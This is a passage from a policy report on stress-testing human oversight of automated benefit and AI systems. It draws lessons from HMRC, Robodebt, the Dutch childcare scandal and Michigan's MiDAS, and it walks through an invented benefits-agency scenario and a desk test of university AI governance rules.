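HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first and gives people at least a month to respond before suspending anything. It has added ferry and rail data, excluded people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cut the evidence it requires from four documents to two. At first it opened only 50 new enquiries a week, had a separate team check every case, and called claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. A director-led group oversees the work and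 decides when to expand it.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, nearly half of them because the claimant was ineligible. That is an improvement on 39 percent in the first rollout, but the rate may change a lot as the other cases close, since eligible claimants' cases closed sooner in the first rollout. Marks also expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024, and says HMRC may search a longer period of travel to make up some of the difference. He promises safeguards against investigating absences that predate a claim. An unnoticed extension of the search period contributed to the first failure, so it would be sensible to stress-test this change before it takes effect.

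The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, has since announced an inquiry into how government can manage the risks of trying new ways to tackle fraud, with written evidence due by 3 July (*HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026). Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called HMRC's data-led approach innovative but the first rollout "poorly managed" (Dunton, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, 2026).

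The Public Accounts Committee's later report, *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026), drew on a survey of people claiming from several government compensation schemes, in which 76 percent of respondents said the process was distressing or retraumatising. The committee wants an independent body to run such schemes, because victims lose trust when they must seek redress from the organisation that harmed them. Child Benefit claimants were in the same position with HMRC, though the report did not examine their case.

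### Three failures that lasted longer

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, miscalculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then honestly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those with no earnings. Officials had previously investigated mismatches between tax records and the earnings that welfare recipients reported, often by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, the government demanded repayment unless the person could disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

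The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, a tribunal also ruled against individual debts. The department kept using the method against other people and did not appeal, so no higher ruling settled the question. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, and the government announced refunds the following May. A class action added A$112 million in compensation in 2021. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

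In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority reclaimed entire allowances over minor errors. Parents received the allowance in advance and had to pay a small share of the childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove part of that payment, the authority could demand back the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for review, and nationality was one of the model's indicators. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the staff who reviewed high-risk applications received no explanation of the risk scores.

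In 2017 an internal lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the authority had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman criticised its handling of the same cases that year. Courts nevertheless upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised them along with ministers, officials and parliament. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, well above the early estimate of 26,000 families. Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, but many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses.

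Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it averaged earnings, spreading each quarter's total evenly across its weeks. When the result conflicted with a claim, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person did not reply within ten days, the result could be an automatic finding of fraud and a penalty of four times the disputed amount. The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85 percent of about 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Of another 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part, 44 percent were wrong.

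Claimants' representatives sued in federal court in April 2015, but the agency let the system keep deciding fraud cases by itself until August. The agency's review took until 2017 and led to about $21 million in refunds. People seeking damages for lost homes or ruined credit had to wait until 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed that they could sue the state. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later.

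HMRC halted its suspensions within three months, while the other three agencies took from almost two years to well over five. One likely reason is that HMRC stopped thousands of regular payments almost at once, on grounds that many families could easily disprove. A debt notice about old earnings is harder to disprove, and each one looks like a private dispute. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands were also defending a reading of the law, so admitting one mistake would have called thousands of other decisions into question.

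### Failures that stay hidden

All four cases concern the pursuit of suspected overpayments, where people know they have lost money. If a system leaves eligible people off a list for help, they may never complain, because they don't know they should have been on it. Small groups are also easy to miss. Northern Ireland made up only about 3.5 percent of HMRC's enquiries, and reporters might have taken longer to see a pattern if the people affected had not shared a route through Dublin.

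Public failures are also a biased sample of institutions, because they overrepresent places where correction failed and leave out those where a caseworker caught the same error early. Researchers therefore cannot use them to calculate how often a dropped check leads to disaster or to determine which safeguard works best. Hindsight also distorts the record, because an investigator knows which of many warnings turned out to matter. For example, HMRC's calls had also reached 10 percent of open enquiries for a week in August, when there were only 85 of them, and a manager could reasonably have seen little cause for concern.

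An institution can partly correct for this by applying the five questions to its own records, including successful appeals, payments that staff quietly reinstated, and workarounds that managers never heard about. Near misses are especially useful because they may show that a safeguard depends on one attentive person. Staff will be more willing to report them if they don't expect blame.

### Recurring failures

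The table lists six patterns for testers to look for. The evidence is weakest for disputes between agencies and vendors. HMRC's supplier was another department, and HMRC insisted that the data sharing was working as expected while acknowledging problems in its own enquiries. Private contractors helped build MiDAS, and claimants spent years in federal court trying to hold both officials and contractors responsible.

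Some theoretical work suggests the same problem may occur elsewhere. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) argue in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* that the mandates of IT, security, legal and procurement teams all exclude frontline use of AI, so none of these teams is accountable for an incident, and that standard contracts do not fill this gap. Their typology comes from a literature review focused on cybersecurity, and they have yet to test it with case studies or interviews.

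| Recurring failure | How it appeared | What to look for in another institution |
|---|---|---|
| A check dropped when scaling up | HMRC moved its payroll check to the end; Robodebt largely abandoned checks with employers | Differences between the pilot procedure and the one staff follow now |
| Warnings with no route to a decision-maker | Calls to HMRC rose for weeks; Robodebt continued despite tribunal rulings | The person who receives complaints and lost appeals, and what she can do about them |
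| Nominal human review | Dutch reviewers saw no reasons for a risk score; Michigan staff took part in thousands of wrong findings | Time per case, the information reviewers see, and how often they disagree with the system |
| Burden of proof put on the citizen | HMRC asked for tickets and medical records; Robodebt recipients needed old payslips | What happens to someone who does not reply, or who has to prove that an event never took place |
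| No way to reopen past decisions | Michigan took until 2017 to review its fraud findings; Dutch parents are still waiting for full assessments | Whether staff can find and reverse every affected decision without waiting for individual appeals |
| Vendor and agency each pointing to the other | HMRC defended the data sharing while families were disputing its results; Michigan claimants sued both officials and contractors | A named person on each side with a duty to investigate, and a contract that says who pays for repair |

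## Building the scenario

A scenario is a written account of an invented failure, detailed enough for participants to make the decisions they would face if it were real. Past cases supply the sequence of mistakes, and the writer adapts it to the deployment under test. The work has six steps:

1. Choose the oversight or correction function to test.
2. Write down what a good response would be.
3. Choose a failure that puts that function under strain.
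4. Fix the people, data, powers and dates.
5. Write injects that each force one decision.
6. Ask someone outside the project whether the story is plausible.

Designers should choose a function to test before they move to the third step and choose a failure, even though a dramatic failure is easier to imagine. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies and concluded that designers should settle on one main aim first, because the type of exercise, the questions and the evaluation all depend on it. One of the studies, which drew on 31 tabletop exercises, recommended building an exercise around a known problem, such as confusion over roles, rather than around a scenario. The evidence is limited, since most of the studies report what designers learned from a single exercise, and only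 six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

### An invented benefits agency

This full worked example uses the benefits agency that stops payments to people who seem to have moved abroad. The agency and its figures are invented. Its vendor's model flags 4,000 households a month, their payments stop automatically, and nobody reviews a case unless the household appeals. Four reviewers together decide 100 appeals a week, or about 433 a month.

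During the pilot, the model flagged 4,000 households a month, and 10 percent of the flags were wrong. About 400 households a month lost money in error, and the reviewers could keep up. Then the vendor updates the model, and the share of wrong flags rises to 30 percent. The total on the dashboard looks normal because the model still flags 4,000 households a month, but 1,200 of them now lose money in error.

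The reviewers need 12 weeks to clear one month's errors. If every wrongly suspended household appeals and nobody else does, 1,200 appeals arrive each month and the reviewers decide 433, so the backlog grows by about 770 a month. After three months, 2,300 appeals are waiting, and a household that appeals then will wait about 23 weeks for a decision.

When fewer people appeal, the queue is shorter but the harm is worse. If only 36 percent of the wrongly suspended households appeal, the reviewers keep pace and managers see no backlog, while nearly 770 households a month never get their money back. This is a realistic danger. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied American disability benefits and argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors.

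The arithmetic also leaves out repeat calls. Daw and colleagues modelled the call centres that handle food benefits in Missouri, where callers abandoned 32 percent of the calls that reached the queue for mandatory interviews. Someone who gives up on an ordinary helpline may go elsewhere, but people who need food benefits call again, so a backlog generates more calls. If the invented agency's reviewers also answer the phones, they will clear fewer than 100 appeals a week while the queue grows.

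An error rate of 30 percent is not extreme, given that 59 percent of the families whose benefits HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on American food benefits and assumes a somewhat lower rate, with 20 percent of flags wrong. In that design, however, a person reviews each flag before the agency authorises payment, so a wrong flag wastes the reviewer's time instead of cutting off a household's income, as it does in the invented agency.

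### Setting the function and the standard

The invented agency decides to test correction, that is, whether it can stop the wrongful suspensions and restore the money, including to households that never appeal. If it wanted to test oversight instead, it could use the same failure but give participants only the dashboard and the weekly complaints figures, then see how long they took to suspect the model.

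Organisers should write down the standard for a good response before the exercise, because afterwards they will be tempted to settle for whatever the participants managed. Under the agency's standard, someone with the authority to pause the automatic suspensions does so within one working day of a credible warning, without needing the vendor's consent. Staff then list every household suspended since the update and restore payments while they check. They use some means other than the address on file to contact people who have not appealed. Finally, a named official explains the episode to a body that can question her and impose consequences.

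The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a useful source of such standards. It comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its items include authority for operators to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal, a maximum workload for each shift, a procedure for settling disagreements between reviewers, and appeals that people can easily use. The checklist is meant for self-assessment, so the scenario writer has to turn its items into something an observer can see. For example, "Operators have authority to stop the system" becomes "the duty manager pauses the process within an hour and can name the rule that allows it".

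The standard should allow different solutions. An agency that keeps the model running but has a person confirm each suspension might do as well as one that switches the model off, if it has enough staff to do the checking.

### Choosing the failure

For a first test, an accident is usually a better choice than an attack. In 2021, In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, analyzed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95 percent were unintentional (reported in Brennen, 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). Typical causes included user error, discrimination and data drift, in which the world comes to differ from the data the model learned from. The true share of attacks may be higher, since victims can miss an attack or not report it. The figures also predate the widespread use of generative AI, so they are a poor guide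 to how common attacks are now.

An accident is also a harder test of governance than an attack. Staff who discover an intruder know to call the security team, but when a vendor's update goes wrong, people may disagree for weeks about whether anything has happened. An attack makes a good second scenario if, for example, the security and benefits teams have never had to decide together who tells claimants about tampered records.

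The writer must also choose between a sudden failure and a slow one. If the model suspended 4,000 households overnight, the agency would learn whether anyone could stop it quickly. A gradual rise in errors tests whether anyone connects small signs, but it is difficult to stage because participants suspect a problem from the start. The writer can hide the signs among ordinary reports, most of them irrelevant, and ask participants what they would do about each. Chambers and colleagues also recommend a realistic time frame and some ambiguity in the early information. The invented failure has a sudden cause, the update, but its symptoms accumulate over several weeks.

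One failure is enough for a first exercise. If the AI system develops a fault and the payment system crashes in the same week, testers cannot tell which problem caused the response to fail. Real failures do coincide, as several did at HMRC. A reasonable compromise is to test one AI fault under the institution's normal constraints, such as too few reviewers, then add a second fault when repeating the exercise.

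Participants should know which deployment the exercise concerns, but not how it will fail. The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), a guide for facilitators, has them read about good AI practice beforehand and see the scenario for the first time on the day. This prevents rehearsed answers. Concealing the deployment as well would achieve little, and people might arrive without the contract or procedures they need.

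### Raising the AI's independence in steps

A single scenario shows whether an institution can cope with an AI system as it runs today. To find out how much AI independence the institution's arrangements can support, testers can repeat the scenario with the AI doing more of the work by itself. Poudyal uses three levels. In augmentation, a person keeps real control and the AI helps. In delegation, the AI carries out a limited task while a person sets the goal and reviews the result. In autonomous substitution, the AI has standing authority to act, with little review at the time.

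At every level, the invented agency's task is to find households that have moved abroad and stop their payments. At the first level, the model produces a list and a caseworker investigates each household before deciding. At the second, the model prepares the suspension and a caseworker approves or rejects it. At the third, which is how the agency now operates, the model's flag stops the payment, and a person gets involved only if someone appeals.

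The households, the data and the 30 percent error rate stay the same at every level. If the response works at the second level and fails at the third, the added independence is the likely reason. The breakpoint is the first level at which the written rules no longer produce an accountable response. An agency that knows its breakpoint can repair its rules before it automates further, or decide not to automate further.

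The method is somewhat artificial. Agencies usually give a system more independence so that it can handle more cases, so a real move from the second level to the third would probably also increase the number of flags. Testers can change the volume in a separate run, which keeps the two effects separate.

### Why human review may not catch the errors

Participants will often say that a reviewer would have noticed the problem, so the scenario needs a believable reason why reviewers did not. There are several in the research literature.

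The best-known is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, the same 30 percent error rate as in the invented agency. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent.

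Evidence from social services is more mixed. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult questions about food benefits. Without help, the caseworkers answered 49 percent correctly. Suggestions from a highly accurate chatbot raised this by 27 percentage points, but on easy questions a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. They also rejected good advice, reaching only 65 percent on the hardest questions even when every suggestion was right. The caseworkers seem to have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, which is a different problem from trusting the chatbot too much.

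Reviewers also catch some kinds of errors more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that they were told an AI had extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. When they had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they caught fewer errors but also made fewer unnecessary corrections, so their overall accuracy did not fall. In the invented agency, a reviewer would probably spot a misspelled surname more easily than a faulty assumption about what counts as evidence of moving abroad.

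Other research suggests that automation bias may be weaker in practice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from online workers with no stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker among experts doing work that resembled their jobs. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores and cites evidence that the scores' influence declined over time. A scenario in which every reviewer approves whatever the computer proposes would therefore be hard to defend.

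Working conditions are a safer explanation to write into a scenario, because they can cause even a careful reviewer to fail. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish employment service in which an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Under Robodebt, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued. Attentive reviewers may also put their employer's interests first. In an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

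*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when a system produces work faster than people can review it. Reviewers tire of repeated approval requests and start approving them by reflex, which can happen long before any visible failure.

In the invented agency, that point can arrive quickly. If each of its four reviewers works 35 hours a week, they have 84 minutes for each appeal. To keep up with 1,200 appeals a month, they would have to decide each one in 30 minutes. Participants will probably suggest moving the human check earlier, so that someone reviews all 4,000 flags before any payment stops. The same four people would then have nine minutes per household. Reviewing every flag can work only if the agency hires more reviewers or the model flags fewer households.

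Reviewers make mistakes even when they have enough time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes that human review corrects 80 percent of the real errors it examines. At that rate, 240 of the invented agency's 1,200 wrongly suspended households would lose their appeals. A real institution can replace this assumption with its own figure by planting known errors among reviewers' cases and counting how many they catch. The EDPS checklist recommends doing this where it would not harm anyone.

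### The scenario card

The scenario card puts the fixed facts on one page, so the facilitator doesn't have to make them up when someone asks. For a real institution, the writer should copy each person's powers from its rules and contracts. If the card gives a manager a power she doesn't have, the exercise will hide any gap that her lack of that power creates.

| Field | Entry for the invented agency |
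|---|---|
| Function tested | Correction: stopping wrongful suspensions and restoring payments |
| What the system does | Flags 4,000 households a month as having moved abroad; their payments stop automatically after ten days |
| Benefit | Correctly stops payments to 2,800 households a month |
| Failure | After an update, the model treats an unanswered letter as evidence that a household has left |
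| People harmed | 1,200 households a month, many in temporary accommodation where post goes missing |
| Participants | Complaints manager, operations manager, head of appeals, contract manager, lawyer, press officer, chief executive |
| Data they can see | Total flags, appeals and complaints, but no count of wrong flags |
| Powers | The operations manager may pause the system "in an emergency", which no rule defines; only the vendor can restore payments in bulk |
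| Dates | Payments first stop because of the fault in week 1; the vendor cannot confirm the cause before week 10 |
| Limits | There is no attacker, and no extra reviewers can start before week 12 |
| Question | Can the agency stop the harm and repair it without waiting for the vendor or for appeals? |

The system's benefit belongs on the card because it gives participants a reason to hesitate before switching the system off. In this scenario, each month's pause means paying 2,800 households that are no longer eligible.

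The failure is also harder to correct because households that did not receive the first letter may not receive the notice of suspension either. The people the model harms most are therefore among the least likely to appeal.

### Writing the injects

An inject should reach a particular person and require a decision by a particular time. A participant can answer "Complaints are rising; how would you respond?" by saying that she would look into it. It is better to tell her that the next batch of payments stops at midnight and ask whether she will let that happen. Chambers and colleagues also favour specific questions with a time limit, such as whether schools should close at this point in an outbreak.

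| Week | Inject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A housing charity forwards 14 complaints from families in temporary accommodation, all suspended in the past three weeks | Does the complaints manager treat them as 14 separate cases or report a suspected fault? |
| 4 | A reviewer warns that in 40 of her last 50 cases, the only evidence was an unanswered letter | Does the operations manager pause automatic suspensions today? |
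| 5 | The vendor replies that the model meets the accuracy target in its contract and advises against any pause | Does the chief executive act on the reviewer's evidence or the vendor's assurance? |
| 6 | A journalist asks whether the agency will contact households that have not appealed | Does the agency write to everyone suspended since the update before it knows who is eligible? |
| 8 | A court gives the agency two weeks to decide every outstanding appeal or restore the payments | Does the agency restore all the appellants' payments without reviewing them first? |

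Each inject has to work whatever participants decided earlier. If the operations manager paused the system in week 4, the vendor's reply becomes a request to restart it. If she left it running, the reply gives her a reason to keep waiting. In either case, the chief executive has to choose whom to believe.

The court's deadline forces the agency to decide what to do about the backlog. By the end of week 8, the fault has caused about 2,200 wrongful suspensions, and the reviewers have cleared 800 of them. If all the households appealed, the remaining 1,400 or so appeals would take 14 weeks to review. Even if the operations manager had paused the system at the end of week 4, about 300 appeals would remain, which would take three weeks. The agency must therefore restore some payments without review, although in reality some of the people who appealed would be ineligible. It also needs the vendor's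 help to restore the payments in bulk, so a poor relationship with the vendor after week 5 may now cause problems.

The deadline has a precedent in *Holmes v. Knodell*, where a US district court ruled that Missouri had violated food-benefit applicants' right to due process because its call centres were too congested for people to complete a required interview. Some had called ten to twenty times without getting through. Daw and colleagues believe this was the first ruling that an operational system had violated that right. The case shows that an agency can end up in court over a queue even if no single decision breaks a rule.

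### How scenarios go wrong

A scenario card that describes the model's inputs in detail can turn the discussion into troubleshooting, with the data team diagnosing the fault while everyone else listens. The National AI Centre warns that participants may also concentrate on fixing the tool or blaming the vendor, and advises facilitators to bring them back to who is accountable and how the organisation deals with the harm. The writer can help by withholding the cause, as the invented card does until week 10. Brennen notes that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, so the delay is realistic. She recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan for that period.

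In other exercises, one capable person solves the whole problem. Suppose an analyst at the agency knows how to restore payments with a script she wrote years ago. The group will be relieved and move on, even though the exercise has just shown that the agency's correction procedure depends entirely on her. Organisers should record this as a finding and then send an inject saying that she is on leave.

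The system's owner should supply the facts for the scenario, and someone else should choose the failure. The owner knows the deployment best, but she has an interest in choosing a failure that her safeguards would catch, and she may honestly believe they work. Her scenario might begin, for example, with the dashboard raising an alert on the second day.

If the scenario is too extreme, participants dismiss it. They could reasonably object to one in which every flag is wrong, hackers delete the backups and the vendor goes bankrupt in the same week. Each main element should have happened somewhere or follow from a weakness the institution already knows about. A mild failure can be demanding enough, since a 30 percent error rate by itself overwhelms the invented agency's reviewers.

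Someone outside the project should check the scenario for these faults. A caseworker from another office could judge whether the complaints sound real, and a welfare adviser might know of a group the writer has overlooked, as HMRC overlooked families in Northern Ireland. The reviewer should also check that participants hold the powers on the card and that no existing alarm would have ended the story in week 1.

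Scoring the scenario against a list can make this check more consistent, but it doesn't replace an outsider. Poudyal scored his scenarios from 0 to 2 on eight criteria, including plausibility, evidence and relevance. A scenario needed at least 12 of 16 points and no zeros, and all those he kept scored 15 or 16. The high scores show that the scenarios followed his method, but he had written them himself and doesn't present the scores as external validation.

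### Drafting scenarios with generative AI

Generative AI can do much of the writing. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Tabletop Exercise Development* (2025) recommends it for governments that lack the staff or money to design exercises. The paper, published by MS-ISAC, an American organisation that supports state and local governments on cybersecurity, notes that users must supply detailed data and instructions to get a useful scenario. A model told only that an agency pays benefits will probably produce a generic story about bias or a data breach.

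The National AI Centre used AI to help generate its three generic scenario concepts, about a misleading chatbot, an unfair recruitment tool and a grant application with false citations. Almost any organisation could usefully discuss them for an hour, but a particular agency will not learn from them that its operations manager lacks a definition of "emergency".

It is safest for people to decide the facts and for a language model to write the documents. Härer (2026) describes a similar system in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*. The system first sets out the events, evidence and tasks in a structured model of the incident, and a language model then writes selected text from it. Härer tried this on one exercise, an attack that began with a phishing email and ended in ransomware, and found that the exercise's parts were consistent with one another.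 For the invented agency, staff would complete the card and choose the five decisions themselves. The language model could then write the 14 complaints in different voices, the vendor's evasive reply and the journalist's email.

People still have to check every document. A fluent draft might give the agency a legal power that doesn't exist, or mention in week 3 something that participants shouldn't learn until week 10. Gosciak and colleagues set a good example when preparing their caseworker experiment. They used GPT-4 to draft questions about food benefits, then had two experts independently confirm each answer. Checking takes time, so AI may save less work than the speed of the first draft suggests.

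Confidentiality is another concern, because a good scenario describes exactly where an institution is weak. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) points out that organisations can run smaller language models on their own computers without sending sensitive data to an outside company. An agency that can't do this could leave out names, contract terms and security details, then add them by hand. It should be especially careful not to send a draft to a service run by the vendor whose system it will test.

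## Testing the written rules before testing the people

Before the invented benefits agency brings seven people together for an exercise, an analyst can check whether its written rules would let them do what the scenario requires. In week 4, the operations manager must decide whether to pause the automatic suspensions. She may do so "in an emergency", but no rule defines one. An analyst reading the agency's delegations of authority would notice this in an afternoon. If nobody notices it until the exercise, the managers may spend an hour arguing about the word and never discuss how to restore the payments. Even if the agency can't fix the rule in time, the organisers will know where the discussion is likely to stall and can prepare an inject to move it on.

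A desk test is also easier to repeat than an exercise. People who have worked through a scenario already know what the fault was, so they can't respond to it as new a second time. An analyst can run the same scenario against the rules after every amendment and check whether the result has changed. A desk test takes little staff time, too. In the most detailed example so far, Poudyal worked alone and took about two weeks in July and August 2026 to run 15 scenarios against the published rules of five universities in Western Australia.

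### How the method works

On 20 July 2026, before testing, Poudyal froze his scenarios, his scoring rules and copies of 133 public documents, ranging from 17 at Edith Cowan University to 38 at Curtin University. The documents covered privacy, student appeals, procurement and research ethics as well as AI, because the answer to a new AI problem may be in a policy that never mentions AI. He let web pages clarify how a binding rule worked, but not override it. Before recording anything as missing, he searched all of that university's documents for synonyms, related roles and cross-references.

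The scenarios form five families, each with one scenario of augmentation, one of delegation and one of autonomous substitution. In the representation family, for instance, an AI system first helps a student follow a lecture, then attends in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal. All 15 scenarios had passed Poudyal's quality screen for plausibility, evidence and relevance. Running each scenario at each university produced 75 cases.

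In every case, he scored six links in the chain from a problem to an accountable response. The scale runs from 0 to 3.

| Link | Question | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Do the rules recognise who is acting, what the AI does and where? | Nothing applies | The rules cover this situation explicitly |
| Authority | Does someone have the power to decide and a basis for deciding? | No role named | A named role with criteria, a process and a route to review |
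| Coherence | Do the rules agree with one another? | Direct contradiction | The rules clearly point the same way |
| Procedure | Can the person affected follow a series of steps? | No usable route | A full sequence with requirements and timing |
| Safeguards | Do the rules protect the rights at stake? | A critical protection is missing | Specific protections, oversight and remedy |
| Adaptation | Can the institution notice change and revise its rules? | No review mechanism | Scheduled and event-triggered reviews with an owner |

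Fixed criteria then turn the scores into an outcome. A case counts as resolved if the written rules prescribe an answer and score 3 on scope, authority, procedure and safeguards, and at least 2 on coherence. If the rules leave the decision to someone's judgement, the case can count as resolved through structured discretion, but only if they score at least 2 on both authority and procedure and the person affected can seek a review or appeal.

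Poudyal classifies a case as indeterminate if scope, procedure or safeguards scores 0, or if authority scores 0 or 1. Cases that avoid these scores but still lack a complete route are also indeterminate, and he calls them near misses. He has a separate category, documentary conflict, for rules that contradict each other when nothing determines which one prevails.

Poudyal does not add up the scores, because a strong link cannot make up for a broken one. Suppose the benefits agency's rules on suspensions score 3 for scope, coherence and procedure, 2 for safeguards and adaptation, and 1 for authority, because nobody has defined "emergency". The total is 14 out of 18, an average of 2.3. A second agency scores 2 on every link. Its rules let the duty manager pause the system once wrongful suspensions pass a stated number, and households can ask for a review. An average would rank the first agency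 higher, although only the second has given someone a usable power to stop the harm. Under his rules, the first agency's case is indeterminate and the second's is resolved through structured discretion.

The rule that every link must hold has exceptions. Adaptation is scored but not used in the published rules for deciding outcomes, so a case's outcome depends on the other five links. Structured discretion also allows a score of 1 for safeguards. That may be reasonable for a student who wants help with a group project, but a benefits agency using the method should probably require at least 2, because a weak safeguard there can leave a household without income.

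### What the universities' rules could handle

Six of the 75 cases were resolved, 14 were resolved through structured discretion, and 55 were indeterminate. None involved documentary conflict. The table shows how many of the five universities had a governed route for each scenario, meaning either of the two resolved outcomes. The figure for help with drafting is the published total minus the figures for the other families.

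| Family | Augmentation | Delegation | Autonomous substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Helps draft work: 2 | Produces an assignment: 4 | Completes a semester's work: 0 |
| Representation | Assists privately in lectures: 0 | Attends for the student: 0 | Represents the student in an appeal: 0 |
| Collaboration | Assists a group: 4 | Takes on delegated group work: 0 | Acts autonomously in a group: 0 |
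| Research | Summarises literature: 5 | Produces synthetic evidence: 0 | Conducts research: 0 |
| Integration | Remembers one course: 5 | Builds a profile across courses: 0 | Acts across university systems: 0 |
| All families | 16 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The totals fall steeply as the AI becomes more independent, and the four delegation cases that are governed all concern assessment. In the other families, the number of governed cases drops from 14 of 20 to zero once the AI carries out a task itself. Poudyal argues that universities first encountered generative AI as a cheating problem, so their rules work best when the AI resembles a tool that a student might misuse. The rules on integration, for example, could assign responsibility within one course, but no university had settled who would own a profile that combined several courses. Public agencies that share data face the same difficulty,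 as HMRC did with the Home Office's travel records.

Assessment is an exception to the general pattern, because the universities coped better with an AI that produced an assignment than with one that helped to draft it. Integrity rules already cover work that a student did not write, whereas help with a draft can be harder to classify. Poudyal places the breakpoint at the first level with a broken link, and ignores near misses. In the assessment family, two universities had their breakpoint at augmentation, but at least one of them resolved the delegation case. An institution can therefore use its breakpoint to decide where to look first, but should still test the higher levels.

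Authority was a broken link in all 50 cases that had one, and in 30 of them it was the only break. The other 20 also had missing safeguards, an unrecognised situation or a procedure that led nowhere, often in combination. All 50 already had a named role, but it lacked adequate criteria or a process, so naming another responsible officer would not fix the main weakness.

Structured discretion can give staff a usable role without a detailed rule for every situation. "Ask your lecturer" is not enough if the lecturer has no criteria and the student cannot challenge the answer. In the benefits agency, a rule might let a caseworker disregard an unanswered letter if the household lives in temporary accommodation, require her to record her reason within five days, and allow the household to ask a senior officer for a review. She still exercises judgement, but she knows what to base it on and someone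 can check it. All 14 cases that the universities governed through structured discretion were at augmentation. Poudyal warns that a vague referral can look flexible while passing the risk to students or frontline staff.

Averaging the universities' scores could also be misleading. The augmentation cases averaged about 2.3 out of 3 across the six links, yet nine of the 25 were indeterminate.

### How far to trust the results

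Poudyal wrote the scenarios, assigned all 450 scores and audited his own work. He also expected governance to weaken as AI moved away from assessment, so his scores tested his own prediction. He says he fixed the rules before he began, and that his records link each score to the documents behind it so others can challenge the scores. He accepts that this does not make his judgement independent. Fixing the rules prevented him from redefining failure once he saw the results, but he could still read an ambiguous clause harshly. The remedy is for other researchers to score the same documents without seeing his scores and measure how often the scores agree.

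The difference between a score of 1 and a score of 2 on authority deserves the most attention, because much of the result depends on it. The published averages and failure counts imply that every missing safeguard, unrecognised situation and dead-end procedure occurred at autonomous substitution. At the two lower levels, all 25 cases with a broken link failed on authority alone. A reader who scored authority more generously might therefore find more governed cases at delegation, although those cases would still need an adequate procedure and a route to review. The finding for autonomous substitution is more robust, because 20 of its 25 cases would have failed on another link anyway.

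Poudyal defends the strict threshold by arguing that a single missing element can leave someone without an answer. He treats silence in the documents as neither permission nor prohibition. He concedes that staff may improvise a workable response where the rules are incomplete, and he recommends rerunning the analysis with different thresholds. Anyone with the individual scores could do that without rereading the documents.

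Another limitation is that Poudyal used only public documents. A university may keep its working procedures on an internal site, in which case the study would understate how prepared it is. Poudyal responds that students and outside partners usually have only the public rules to go on, and that he recorded pages he could not access as inaccessible, not as proof that a rule did not exist. Repeating the study with internal documents would show how much difference they make. An institution testing itself can include them from the start. This is essential for the benefits agency, because the clause that lets only the vendor restore payments in bulk is in a contract that the public may never see.

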